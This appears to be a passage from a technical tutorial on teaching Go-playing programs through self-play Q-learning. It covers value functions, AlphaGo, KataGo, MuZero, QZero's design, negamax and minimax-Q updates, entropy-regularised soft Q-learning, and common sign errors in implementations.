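# Learning Go by self-play Q-learning, without human game records

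## Go, self-play and value functions

Self-play Q-learning trains a computer program to play a game well without showing it how anyone else plays. The program starts with the rules and plays more or less at random. It then plays both sides of a very large number of games, from which it learns to give every possible move a number that estimates how the game will end if it plays that move. Go is a hard game to try this on. Plaat (2020) recounts in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, that a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, while Go programs stayed at amateur level for years afterwards.

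In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections, or points, of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Black goes first. Stones never move once placed, but the opponent can capture them. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and an opponent who fills the last one removes the whole group. In a position called ko, the players could capture and recapture a single stone forever, so the rules forbid an immediate recapture that would restore the previous position. Players may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Under area scoring, the Chinese method, each player then counts their own stones on the board plus the empty points that only their stones surround. White adds a bonus, called komi, as compensation for moving second. Komi is 7.5 points under Chinese rules, and the half point makes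 a draw impossible.

### Why the game is hard to learn

Go is difficult partly because players have so many moves to choose from. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) gives about 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game, against 35 and 80 for chess. Programs that train on their own games play even longer ones. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt a Go program from scratch, gives a figure of 250 to 300 moves in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Eric Jang*. Human players stop once they agree on who owns what, whereas a computer's scoring routine treats every stone on the board as alive, so a doomed group counts for its owner until it is captured.

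It is also hard to tell who is ahead. A chess program can get a rough idea by counting pieces. Counting stones is less useful in Go, because strong players capture relatively few, and a stone from the opening may matter only a hundred moves later, when a fight reaches it. According to Plaat, nobody has found a rule of thumb that estimates territory accurately and quickly enough for a program to use during play. Looking ahead helps human players in places, and Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski note in *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go* that even beginners may read up to 60 moves deep in some situations. But such reading is narrow and local, and the player must still judge the position it leads to.

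Learning from experience is also difficult because the rules give no reward before the end of the game. After losing a 300-move game, a program has only the result to learn from. The mistake may have come at move 12 or move 212, and most of the other moves may have been good. The program has to divide credit and blame for one final result among all the decisions that led to it, which Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, calls the temporal credit assignment problem.

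### One small endgame

Value functions are the usual solution to that problem, and a nearly finished game can illustrate them. Suppose Black has 184 points and White has 176, all the groups are safe, and either player can fill the one remaining neutral point. It is Black's turn. Leaving aside moves inside settled territory, each player can either take the point or pass.

If Black takes the last open point, the count becomes 185 to 176 and Black wins by 1.5 points after komi. If Black passes and White takes it, the count is 184 to 177 and White wins by half a point. If both pass, the game ends at 184 to 176 and Black wins by half a point. A win is scored as +1 and a loss as −1.

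A *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to each legal move in a position. A beginner might follow a coin-flip policy here, taking the point half the time and passing otherwise. The *state value*, V(s), is the expected result of the game from position s, for the player to move. The *action value*, Q(s,a), is the expected result for that same player after playing move a in position s. Both values depend on the policy the two sides follow afterwards, as well as on the position.

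With two coin-flippers at the board, taking the point still wins for certain, so Q(s, take) is +1. After a pass, White takes the point half the time and Black loses; the other half White passes and Black wins. Q(s, pass) is therefore 0. The state value is the average of the action values, weighted by the policy:

V(s) = ½ × (+1) + ½ × 0 = +0.5

A White player who knows what to do always takes the point, and then the numbers change.

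| | Both players flip a coin | Both players play perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Q(s, take), for Black | +1 | +1 |
| Q(s, pass), for Black | 0 | −1 |
| V(s), for Black | +0.5 | +1 |
| Value of the position after Black's pass, for White | 0 | +1 |

If Black passes, it loses half its games against an opponent that picks moves by coin flip and all of them against a competent one. For a learning program, the same kind of change happens in every position. As its play improves, the correct values shift, including those it had already estimated well. The table also shows why action values are useful. A player who has them for every legal move can choose the move with the highest value, without a separate rule for picking moves.

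In *self-play*, the same program plays both Black and White. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines the term a little more widely, to include games against past versions of the program. In the endgame above, self-play starts with two bad players. White often fails to take the point, so Black often passes without losing. After enough games the program learns, from White's side, that taking the point wins. Black's passes then start to lose, and the program can learn from its own games that passing is a mistake. Nobody has to supply a stronger opponent, because the opponent improves at the same rate. Zhang and colleagues warn, however, that self-play can settle on strategies that are not the best ones.

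The program still needs a target for each estimate. Suppose Black has just passed. The program can wait for the end of the game and use the actual result, +1 or −1, as an outcome target for Q(s, pass), but in a single game that result depends on what White happened to do. It can instead use *bootstrapping*, which takes the target from its own current estimate of the next position. If it values that position at +0.6 for White, it can move Q(s, pass) towards −0.6 straight away, with the sign reversed because White's gain is Black's loss. The estimate may already sum up many earlier games, but it may also be wrong. If the program mistakenly values the position at −0.6 for White, it will give Black's pass a target of +0.6 and learn that a losing move is good.

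### Perfect play, and why nobody can compute it

The right-hand column of the table comes from *backward induction*, which starts from finished games and works towards the beginning. The score settles the value of a finished position. One step earlier, the player to move looks at the positions that each move leads to, all of which now have values, and takes the best. That choice fixes the value of the earlier position, and the same step then applies to the position before it. Writing V* and Q* for values under perfect play, and s′ for the position after move a, the whole procedure is

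V*(s) = max over a of Q*(s,a), where Q*(s,a) = −V*(s′)

The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next. In the endgame, White's best reply to a pass is worth +1 to White, so passing is worth −1 to Black. Taking the point is worth +1 to Black, so V*(s), the larger of the two values, is +1.

This argument also holds for larger positions. As Silver and colleagues point out, every game of perfect information has an optimal value function of this kind. In such games, which include Go but not poker, players move one at a time and hide nothing from each other. So in principle, a computer could carry the procedure back to the empty board.

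This has worked for smaller games. Plaat gives an estimate of about 10¹⁸ positions for checkers, and in 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his team proved that perfect play leads to a draw. Their program Chinook already held perfect values for every position with eight or fewer pieces. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ positions, so a machine that could work through a game the size of checkers every second would need about 10¹⁵² seconds. The number of possible games is larger still. With 250 choices at each of 150 moves, there are about 10³⁶⁰ sequences, many of which reach the same positions. Go also lacks the easy starting point that checkers has, where captures leave only a few pieces at the end. A Go board fills up, and there are too many possible finished positions to list.

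Bootstrapping roughly approximates this calculation. It also carries information from the end of the game towards the beginning, but it uses estimates instead of exact values and covers only positions that came up in play. The estimates for the last few moves tend to become accurate first. Learning can then use them to improve the estimates for earlier positions, and so on back towards the opening.

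### Neural networks and tree search

A program cannot store a separate estimate for each of 10¹⁷⁰ positions, so it uses a neural network to generalise from the ones it is trained on. The network is a function with many adjustable weights that takes the board as a grid of numbers and returns, for example, a value or a probability for each move. Training compares the output with a target and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. The same weights are used for every position, so training on one board also changes the output for similar boards. This mostly helps, but a bad target can also make the estimates for other positions worse.

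Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) spends extra computation on one position to choose a move. It grows a tree of likely continuations. In each round it follows promising moves down the tree, with some preference for moves it has seldom tried, until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. It evaluates that position and averages the result into the estimate for every move along the path. After many rounds the program plays the move it visited most often. Early versions evaluated a position by playing quick, partly random games from there to the end. Neural networks can evaluate positions better. Silver and colleagues used one network to suggest moves, which keeps the tree narrow, and another to judge positions, which lets the search stop well before the end of the game.

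### From backgammon to QZero

Programs learned value functions by self-play before there were any strong Go programs. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon learned backgammon this way, using bootstrapped targets. It started from random weights, and its first games could last hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in human games. Tesauro reports that after 200,000 games a small network given only the raw board reached a strong intermediate level, about equal to his earlier program, which had learned from expert games. Versions with hand-designed features, and later a shallow search, came very close to the level of the best human players.

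Self-play was harder to apply to Go than to backgammon. In the 1990s, Schraudolph and colleagues adapted Tesauro's approach to a 9 by 9 board, and their first network needed 659,000 games to narrowly beat a weak program called Wally. A network designed around the regularities of the board did so after 3,000 games of self-play, which suggests that the problem lay more in the network than in the method. Go also lacks the dice that make every backgammon game different, so two copies of a fixed program would repeat the same game forever. To avoid this, Schraudolph and colleagues had the program choose its moves partly at random, favouring those with higher predicted values.

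In 2016 AlphaGo, which combined human game records, self-play and MCTS, beat the top professional Lee Sedol by four games to one. In October of the next year, DeepMind (2017) announced AlphaGo Zero, which used no human game records. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports that AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. David Wu's KataGo followed in 2019 and made this kind of training cheaper by a factor of 40, according to Jang on the Dwarkesh Podcast.

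All three of those programs relied on tree search. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, January 2026) presented QZero, which learned without search and reached strong amateur level with a single network of action values. Its design is close to Tesauro's, but the game is much harder and the network much larger. The result again raises the question, neglected after the success of search, of how well a program can play using one value function trained only on its own games.

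## Giving the program the rules and no games

A program that learns from its own games needs a simulator that runs Go by the rules. When the program picks a move, the simulator places the stone, removes any captured stones, works out which moves are legal next and checks whether the game is over. For QZero, Liu and Wang adapted an open-source simulator called GymGo. Each turn produces a record of the position, the move, the reward, the next position and whether the game has ended. QZero also uses the final result of each game in the first stage of training, but after that it learns from these records alone.

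### Legal moves, scoring and the end of the game

The program chooses among 362 moves, one for each point on the board plus the pass. A *mask*, a list of 362 ones and zeros, blocks illegal moves. These are playing on an occupied point, playing on the point that a ko forbids, and suicide, which means filling the last liberty of one's own group without capturing anything. Without a mask, the program would have to learn from experience that it cannot play on an occupied point.

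The mask excludes only illegal moves, not bad ones. A group in Go is permanently safe if it surrounds two separate empty points, called eyes, because the opponent cannot legally fill either of them. Filling one of your own eyes is legal but usually a serious mistake, so earlier Go programs used hand-written rules to exclude such moves. Silver and colleagues allowed them in AlphaGo Zero, so it had to learn not to kill its own groups.

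Play this bad also needs a different scoring method, because human scoring makes little sense if the game stops before the players have settled the borders. AlphaGo Zero and QZero both trained with Tromp-Taylor scoring, a strict form of area scoring that gives a definite score for any position, even a nonsensical one.

Random games can also be very long. If each player picks at random from 250 legal moves, the chance that both pass in a given pair of turns is 1 in 62,500, and captures keep opening space. Both systems therefore stop a game after 722 moves, twice the number of points on the board, and score the position as it stands. Neither network receives a move count, so it cannot detect when the cut-off is near. This should matter little once games finish well before the limit.

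### What goes into the network

The network receives the position as a stack of 19 by 19 grids called planes. The builder decides what to put in them, and this is the easiest place to slip in knowledge about Go.

For AlphaGo, which also learned from human games, Silver and colleagues used 48 planes. Three show the stones and empty points, eight show how recently each stone was played, and 32 count liberties and possible captures. Another marks legal moves that do not fill the player's own eyes. Two more give the results of ladders. A ladder is a chase in which every move threatens capture and the fleeing group has only one way out, often diagonally across the whole board. Whether it works can depend on a single stone in the far corner. AlphaGo's software read out each ladder beforehand and gave the network the answer. (The last two planes are constants.)

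AlphaGo Zero had to learn ladders on its own, and it did so surprisingly late in training, although they are among the first things human beginners learn.

| Program | Input | Position and history | Go-specific help |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 48 planes, plus one for colour in the value network | Stones and the turns since each was played | Liberties, capture sizes, ladder results, own eyes |
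| KataGo | 18 planes and 10 single numbers | Stones, the last five moves and passes, komi and rules | Liberties, ladders, areas that are permanently safe |
| AlphaGo Zero | 17 planes | The last eight positions and the player to move | None |
| QZero | 2 planes | Current stones, the forbidden ko point and the player to move | None |

The extra help makes learning faster. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, trained a version of KataGo without the Go-specific inputs and without two small adjustments that shorten the endgame. It needed about 1.55 times as much training to reach the same strength. This speedup is a small part of KataGo's total gain in efficiency.

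QZero has the simplest input of the four, with only two planes. One holds −1 for each black stone, +1 for each white stone and 0.5 for a point that ko forbids. The other shows whose turn it is. Liu and Wang kept the input small so that they could store more past moves for training. The two planes take 722 numbers per position, compared with 6,137 for AlphaGo Zero's 17 planes.

The drawback is that QZero has no move history, so the network's input does not show whether the opponent has just passed, even though the simulator keeps track of it. In the endgame from the previous section, Black leads by 184 to 176 with one neutral point left. If White has just passed, a pass by Black ends the game and Black wins. If White has just played a stone, the same pass lets White take the last point and win. The network receives the same input in both cases, so it has to give one value to a move that wins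 in one case and loses in the other. This is harmless here, because Black wins either way by taking the point, but it makes the value of passing unreliable near the end of a game.

Some versions of the rules also forbid a player to recreate any earlier position, and the current stones do not show what those positions were. Silver and colleagues say they included history because of this ban. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, gave their program MuZero the last eight positions in Go and the last 100 in chess, where the history of a game can decide whether it is drawn.

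History also shows where the latest fighting is. An experiment with AlphaGo gives some idea of how much this helps. Silver and colleagues trained networks to predict expert human moves from different inputs, then had each network play, without search, against the one that used all 48 input planes.

| Input | Correct predictions of human moves | Games won against the 48-plane network |
|---|---|---|
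| Stones only (4 planes) | 47.6% | 25% |
| Stones and history (12 planes) | 54.7% | 30% |
| All 48 planes | 55.4% | 50% |

History greatly improved the predictions but barely improved the play. One likely reason is that people often reply near the last move, which makes their replies easier to predict but not necessarily good. The Go-specific planes did the reverse. If the same holds in self-play, QZero loses more by having no liberty counts or ladder results than by having no history. This is very uncertain, since these networks learned from human games, and Liu and Wang did not test QZero with a longer history.

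### Using the symmetry of the board

Rotating or reflecting a Go board does not change the value of the position, so each position has eight equivalent versions. A program that learns a sequence in one corner should not have to learn it again in the other three.

Some early programs built the board's symmetry into the network by forcing its pattern detectors to be symmetric. That can work in small networks but hurts large ones, because the detectors can no longer pick out asymmetric patterns. AlphaGo's builders instead trained it on all eight rotations and reflections of each position. QZero had plenty of data, so Liu and Wang picked one of the eight at random at each step. The trained network's probabilities for the first move of the game were perfectly symmetric.

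Swapping the colours is also a symmetry, except that White gets komi. AlphaGo Zero's planes show the player's own stones and the opponent's stones, so what it learns as Black carries over to White. QZero's planes show black and white stones, so its network has to learn the symmetry from its games.

### Winning, or winning by more

The reward defines what the program is trying to achieve. AlphaGo Zero received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, whatever the margin. QZero's reward also depends on the score. For Black it is

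r = sign(score) × (5 + 2 log₁₀(1 + |score|))

where the score is Black's area minus White's area minus 7.5. White receives the same number with the opposite sign.

| Black wins by | 2 log₁₀(1 + margin) | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 0.35 | 5.35 |
| 10.5 points | 2.12 | 7.12 |
| 100.5 points | 4.01 | 9.01 |

Most of the reward still comes from winning. Turning a half-point loss into a half-point win is worth 10.70, while adding 100 points to a narrow win is worth only 3.66. The logarithm also makes the first few extra points count most.

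Even so, the best move can change. Suppose one move wins by half a point for certain. Another wins by 100.5 points with probability p and otherwise loses by half a point. With rewards of +1 and −1, the safe move is better unless the gamble is also certain to win. With QZero's reward, the gamble is better when

9.01p − 5.35(1 − p) > 5.35

which is true for any p above about 0.745. A player that maximises this reward would give up a certain win for a 75% chance of a huge one. On the losing side, it would accept a certain half-point loss over a 25% chance of a half-point win if the alternative were losing by 100.5. Few real choices are this extreme, but in many endgames the leader can either play safe or try for a few more points.

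QZero's values are also harder to interpret. With rewards of +1 and −1, a value of 0.5 means a 75% chance of winning. A value of 5.35 in QZero could mean a certain narrow win or the risky move just described.

Liu and Wang added the margin term because earlier Go programs often stopped playing for points once the result was hard to change. With a plain win-or-loss reward, a program gains nothing from a good endgame move if a sloppy one also wins. The score also gives useful information for learning, since losing by two points and losing by eighty usually reflect different mistakes. Wu found that KataGo needed about 1.65 times as much training without its extra targets, which were the final score and the owner of each point. But KataGo predicts these separately from the winner, so a program can learn from the score without being rewarded for bigger wins.

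It is not clear whether the margin term made QZero stronger. Liu and Wang did not report a run without it for comparison, and they used a plain +5 or −5 in the first stage of training. The rank QZero later earned against people online depended on winning games, so any game it lost by risking a win for extra points would have counted against it.

### How blank was the slate?

Liu and Wang describe QZero as starting *tabula rasa* (from a blank slate), the same phrase Silver and colleagues use for AlphaGo Zero. Both programs began with random weights and trained on no human games. But Silver and colleagues say they gave AlphaGo Zero the rules, the scoring method, an input shaped like the board, and the board's symmetries. The phrase "without human knowledge" in their paper's title therefore means without human knowledge of how to play well.

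The psychologist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, argued that this is still far from a blank slate. He was writing about AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, a successor that also learned chess and shogi. He described cognition as a function of four things:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for built-in algorithms, r for built-in ways of representing things, k for built-in knowledge and e for experience. In a true blank slate, r and k would be zero and a would be tiny. Marcus's main objection was that DeepMind's programmers had built in tree search, which the programs did not learn. They had also built in *convolution*, in which a network applies the same small pattern detectors everywhere on the board. They had used symmetry for Go but not for chess, where it would have done harm, and that choice also took human judgement.

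Marcus thought that DeepMind's earlier Atari program came closer to a blank slate. It learned video games by Q-learning from the screen and the score, without tree search. He suspected that DeepMind had tried it on Go, failed and not reported it, though he offered no direct evidence. He concluded that AlphaGo's strength came partly from the extra structure.

QZero is a good test of this argument because its method derives from the Atari program's. It reached strong amateur level without search in training or play, so good Go does not require built-in tree search. However, Marcus's claim was about state-of-the-art play, which QZero did not reach. He also doubted only that the Atari program would work *unaltered*, and QZero needed several changes. All three of Liu and Wang's attempts to train it without the special opening stage failed.

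The rest of the objection still applies, because QZero uses almost the same convolutional network as AlphaGo Zero, along with the rules, the grid and the symmetries. In the 1990s, Schraudolph and colleagues found that their network learned from far fewer games once they designed it around the regularities of the board, which supports Marcus's point about the importance of the network. Marcus also counted choices such as the number of layers and the learning rate as built-in structure, and Liu and Wang adjusted QZero's settings frequently during the first two months.

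In *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* (2023), the philosopher Cameron Buckner replies that Marcus's standard is too strict. Even the philosophers most associated with the blank slate assumed that the mind starts with some machinery for learning. A mind with no structure at all would learn nothing from experience. Buckner thinks the useful contrast is between general learning abilities and specific knowledge that someone programs in.

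This seems the better test for Go programs. Convolution is also useful for recognising photographs, so it contains little knowledge of how to play Go, whereas AlphaGo's ladder planes contain the answer to a Go problem. By this standard QZero has very little built-in knowledge of good play, though its builders gave it the rules and the symmetries. This does not settle the wider philosophical argument. *Empiricism in the foundations of cognition* (2023), a review of that debate, concludes that deep learning does not yet strongly support the view that knowledge comes from experience.

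### Learning the rules as well

QZero is model-free, meaning it learns from moves actually played and never looks ahead through hypothetical ones. It still needs the rules to generate its games, but its simulator only has to carry out the move the program has chosen. AlphaGo Zero also used the rules to look ahead, running 1,600 simulations before each self-play move to work out the positions that imagined moves would lead to.

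MuZero keeps the search but replaces the rules inside it with a learned model. One part of its network turns the board into a list of numbers, called a hidden state. A second part computes the next hidden state from the current one and a possible move. A third predicts good moves and the likely winner from a hidden state. Training adjusts the three parts together so that their predictions match what happens in real games and what the search recommends. The hidden states do not have to look like Go boards, as long as they lead to good predictions.

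Inside the search, MuZero has no list of legal moves and no signal that the game has ended. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that the network quickly learned not to suggest moves that never occur in real games. In Go, MuZero slightly outperformed AlphaZero, which used the actual rules in its search. So a program can learn enough about how Go works to plan at a superhuman level.

But the real games still came from a simulator that followed the rules, supplied the legal moves for the current position and reported the winner. To play with no rules in the software, MuZero or QZero would have to use a real board, with a referee to reject illegal moves and announce the result.

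## Writing one value function for both players

The simulator records every self-play move, but the program still needs a rule for turning that record into a target for Q(s,a). Christopher Watkins published such a rule, Q-learning, in 1989. His rule assumes a single player, so using it for Go requires changing one sign.

### From one player to two

With a single player, Q-learning makes this update after each move:

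Q(s,a) ← (1 − η) Q(s,a) + η [r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′,a′)]

The part in square brackets is the target. The learning rate η sets how far the estimate moves towards it, and a discount factor γ below 1 makes distant rewards count for less. QZero uses γ = 1, so a win at move 300 counts as much as one at move 100, and γ can be left out from here on. The target uses the maximum because the same player also chooses the move at s′ and should pick the best.

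In Go, the opponent chooses at s′. The maximum is then the best result the opponent can get, and a program that added it would learn to hand over good positions. As in backward induction, the program has to subtract it:

Q(s,a) = r − max over a′ of Q(s′,a′)

If the move ends the game, Q(s,a) is simply r. Before that, r is zero. Applying the equation twice in the middle of a game gives

Q(s,a) = min over a′ of max over a″ of Q(s″,a″)

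The opponent picks the reply that leaves the first player worst off, and the first player then chooses the best move available. Chess programmers have long calculated this with separate maximising and minimising steps. The negamax convention states every value for the player to move, so negating the value when the turn changes lets a single maximising step serve both players.

The same equation also works for state values. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, train programs with

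V(s) = max over a of [r − V(s′)]

To use this version, a program has to try every legal move in the simulator and evaluate each resulting position. In Hex on a 7 by 7 board, that takes up to 49 network evaluations per decision. A Q network estimates the value of all 362 Go moves in one evaluation, and it can also learn from the record alone.

### Why one function is enough

Subtraction works only in a zero-sum game. QZero's bonus for the winning margin keeps the game zero-sum, because White's reward is always the negative of Black's. If both players could gain from the same move, each would need their own value function.

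Go players take turns, so only one of them has a move to choose in any position. *Zero-sum turn games using Q-learning* (Anderson, Darken and Hespanha, 2025) covers games of this kind, including some in which a player may move several times in a row. Its equation multiplies the next value by −1 if the opponent moves next and by +1 if the same player moves again. In Go a pass counts as a turn, so the multiplier is always −1.

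Anderson and colleagues prove that if a single Q function satisfies this equation everywhere, both players can choose the move with the highest value and never have to randomise. Neither could do better by changing their policy alone, and each is sure of at least the calculated value against any opponent. Anderson and colleagues also prove that in a game like Go, where each move has a definite result and play eventually stops, a table of Q values becomes exact after a finite number of updates. The table starts at zero, each update replaces the old value with the target, and training must keep returning to every move in every position. The values of final moves become exact first.

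QZero does not meet these conditions. It uses a network instead of a table, and it cannot visit every position, so an opponent can steer the game towards positions it has missed. The proof also requires the position to contain everything that affects the rest of the game, but the network's input includes neither the move count nor whether the opponent has just passed. Although the theorem shows that the equation has the right solution for Go, it does not guarantee that QZero's training will find it.

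### When both players move at once

The first version of Q-learning for two opposed players was more complicated. Littman introduced it in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994) to cover games in which both players choose their moves at the same time. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, he recalls thinking about a video game called sumo, where a player needs some random behaviour to fool the opponent.

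Rock-paper-scissors shows the difficulty. No single move is best, because its value depends on what the opponent is choosing at that moment, and any predictable player loses. Littman therefore used values of the form Q(s,a,o), where o is the opponent's simultaneous move. In each position these values form a table of payoffs, and the player looks for the mix of moves with the best guaranteed average:

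V(s) = max over π of min over o of Σ π(a) Q(s,a,o)

The sum runs over the player's own moves a. Each update requires solving a small linear programme, an optimisation problem with linear constraints, to find π. For rock-paper-scissors, the solution is to play each move a third of the time, which gives an average result of zero. Littman called the method minimax-Q.

He tested it on a simple soccer game on a 4 by 5 grid, training two policies with minimax-Q and two with ordinary Q-learning. He then froze each policy and trained a challenger to beat it. The minimax-Q policies won 35.0% and 37.5% of their games against their challengers, somewhat below the 50% that perfect play would achieve. The Q-learning policies won none. One of them, trained against another Q-learner, had won 76.3% of its games against a hand-written opponent, but its play was predictable, and every predictable attack in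 this game has a perfect defence.

This problem does not arise in Go, because the player to move can already see the opponent's last move. In Littman's framework, the waiting player always has exactly one option, so the payoff table shrinks to a single list and the linear programme becomes an ordinary maximum. If Go players moved simultaneously, the table for an empty board would have 362 × 362 = 131,044 entries.

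*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that minimax-Q keeps to its equilibrium strategy even against opponents it could exploit. The negamax equation has the same limitation. It assumes the opponent makes the best reply, so a program that learns negamax values will not set traps for weak players.

### Replacing the maximum with a softer choice

To keep its training games varied, QZero turns the values into probabilities with a *softmax*:

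π(a) = exp(Q(s,a)/α) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)/α)

The sum runs over all legal moves b. Moves with higher values get higher probabilities, and the temperature α sets how much higher. With QZero's setting of 0.081, a move half as likely as another has a value about 0.056 lower.

Because of QZero's reward, how random this makes the play depends on the score. Suppose two moves both win for certain, one by a point more than the other. If they win by 1.5 and 0.5 points, the better move is about 240 times as likely to be played. If they win by 51.5 and 50.5 points, it is only about 1.2 times as likely. So QZero's training games contain more moves that give up points when one side is far ahead.

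The target changes as well. Each player receives a bonus for keeping several moves in play, equal to α times the *entropy* of their move probabilities. Entropy, −Σ π log π, is zero when one move is certain and highest when all moves are equally likely. Liu and Wang use the target

r − Σ π(a′) [Q(s′,a′) − α log π(a′)]

This can be simplified. Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives α log π(a′) = Q(s′,a′) − α log Σ exp(Q(s′,b)/α). The two Q terms in the bracket cancel, leaving the same number for every move, so averaging has no effect. The target is therefore

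r − α log Σ exp(Q(s′,b)/α)

The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is a smooth version of the maximum. It is at least the highest value and exceeds it by at most α log n, where n is the number of legal moves. With 362 moves and α = 0.081, the excess is at most 0.48, which is small compared with the difference of 10.70 between a half-point win and a half-point loss.

As an example, suppose the opponent has three legal replies after some move that earns no immediate reward.

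| Opponent's reply | Value to the opponent | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 77.5% |
| Second | 5.9 | 22.5% |
| Third | −6 | Below 10⁻⁶⁴ |

The average value is about 5.98, lower than 6 because the opponent sometimes plays the second move. The entropy is 0.534, which adds a bonus of 0.081 × 0.534 = 0.043. The total is 6.02, so the target for the original move is −6.02, compared with −6 if the opponent always played the best reply. (QZero also enforces a small minimum probability for each move during self-play, so the third reply would turn up occasionally.)

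Soft Q-learning for two players is older than QZero. *Balancing Two-Player Stochastic Games with Soft Q-Learning* (2018) introduced it as a way to adjust a game's difficulty. *Learning Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games via Entropy-Regularized Policy Approximation* (2020) defines all values from one player's point of view, so its equations need a positive temperature for that player and a negative one for the opponent. QZero can use the same positive temperature for both because it defines values from the point of view of the player whose turn it is.

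### What the values settle on

Liu and Wang describe QZero as learning a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of policies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. In Go, perfect play by both sides is such an equilibrium. But when α is above zero, the equation with the entropy bonus has a different solution.

That solution is a *quantal response equilibrium*. According to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), players in this equilibrium choose better moves more often but do not always choose the best one. Each player's move probabilities are the right soft response to the other's. *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization* (Cen, Wei and Chi, 2021) defines the equilibrium for games with many moves by adding one player's entropy to the value and subtracting the other's, as QZero does.

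The small endgame from the first section shows the difference, with a win scored as +1 and a loss as −1. The table uses α = 1, a much higher temperature than QZero's, to make the effect visible, because at QZero's temperature both players would take the point almost every time. The last column uses the same softmax but leaves the entropy bonus out of the target.

| | Perfect play | α = 1, with bonus | α = 1, without bonus |
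|---|---|---|---|
| White takes the point after a pass | 100% | 88% | 88% |
| Value of passing, for Black | −1 | −1.13 | −0.76 |
| Black takes the point | 100% | 89% | 85% |

The bonus gives passing a value of −1.13, which is worse than any possible result, because White also earns a bonus for having a choice. Without the bonus, the value is the average result against a White player who sometimes errs. This is closer to what Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, call an agent quantal response equilibrium, in which each player favors better moves at every decision but doesn't always choose the best one.

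*Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Ota, Osa and colleagues, 2026) proves that its search-free method, KLENT, converges to this version in games of limited length. This version approaches a Nash equilibrium as α approaches zero. The proof works backwards from the end of the game, where the results are fixed, but simultaneous games have no such starting point. When Ota and colleagues applied the same kind of update to matching pennies, a two-choice relative of rock-paper-scissors, the players' policies kept cycling unless the regularisation was strong enough.

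QZero always chooses the move with the highest value in games against people, but the problem remains because those values come from soft play. Suppose one move leaves the opponent a single good reply worth 6.00, and another leaves five good replies worth 5.95 each. Against perfect play, the second move is better by 0.05. QZero's equation gives the first a value of −6.00 and the second −6.08, because having five equal replies adds a bonus of 0.081 × log 5 = 0.13 to the opponent's value. The program would therefore choose the first move, which is wrong. Such mistakes should be small and mostly affect close choices.

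Liu and Wang planned to remove this bias by gradually lowering α towards zero. Self-play would have continued to use a range of temperatures, from the starting value down to the current one, to keep the games varied. They never did this, because QZero was still improving steadily after five months and was far from convergence. It had therefore not reached the smoothed equilibrium either, and the Nash equilibrium remained a goal.

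Lowering α too soon may slow convergence. Cen and colleagues prove for simpler games that their algorithms reach the smoothed equilibrium faster at a higher temperature, though that equilibrium is further from the Nash equilibrium.

### Do the two players' bonuses cancel?

A Go game can last 300 moves, and a bonus at every move could add up to a large bias. The alternating signs limit this. Writing H₁, H₂ and so on for the entropies at the positions after the current move, the total contribution to Q(s,a) is

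−α (H₁ − H₂ + H₃ − H₄ + …)

The target adds the player's own bonuses and subtracts the opponent's, so they mostly cancel if both players have about equally many reasonable choices. Liu and Wang's Entropy Cancellation Approximation drops the bonuses, leaving the target r − Σ π(a′) Q(s′,a′), which is the average result with no bonus (last column of the table above). Boige and colleagues suggest that errors in the value estimates may partly cancel for the same reason.

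Liu and Wang say the approximation appears to hold but report no measurements. It should fail when one player consistently has more freedom. Suppose an attacker has three equally good forcing moves each time and the defender has only one adequate reply. Each exchange gives the attacker a bonus of 0.081 × log 3, or about 0.09. After 20 exchanges the bonus totals 1.8, about as much as QZero's extra reward for winning by 10.5 points instead of half a point. Few sequences stay this one-sided for so long, but the bias still favours positions that restrict the opponent.

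Liu and Wang conjecture from the approximation that training could work without entropy regularisation, though less stably and efficiently. But entropy in QZero both adds a bonus to the target and keeps the choice of moves random, and the cancellation supports dropping only the bonus.

The KLENT experiments help separate the effect of the entropy bonus from that of choosing moves randomly. KLENT learned well in five board games, including 9 by 9 Go, without an entropy bonus in its targets. When Ota and colleagues also removed entropy from the choice of moves, it did much worse in all five. In Animal Shogi, a small relative of Japanese chess, the win rate rose to 75% and then fell, while the policy became almost entirely predictable. KLENT differs from QZero in other ways, including having a separate policy output, but the results suggest that choosing moves randomly matters more than the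 bonus.

### Common mistakes and their symptoms

Several programming errors produce an equation that looks almost right. Checking for values well above 10.14 can help catch them. Under QZero's reward, that is about the most any Go result can score, and White gets it for owning the whole board. The entropy bonus can push correct values only slightly higher.

The simplest error is a plus sign in front of the next position's value. In the endgame, Black's pass then gets a value of +1, because the update credits White's win to Black. When one side is clearly ahead, the value should normally change sign with each move, but with a plus sign both players seem to be winning. Entropy bonuses also add up instead of cancelling, and at up to 0.48 per move they could push values past 100 in a long game.

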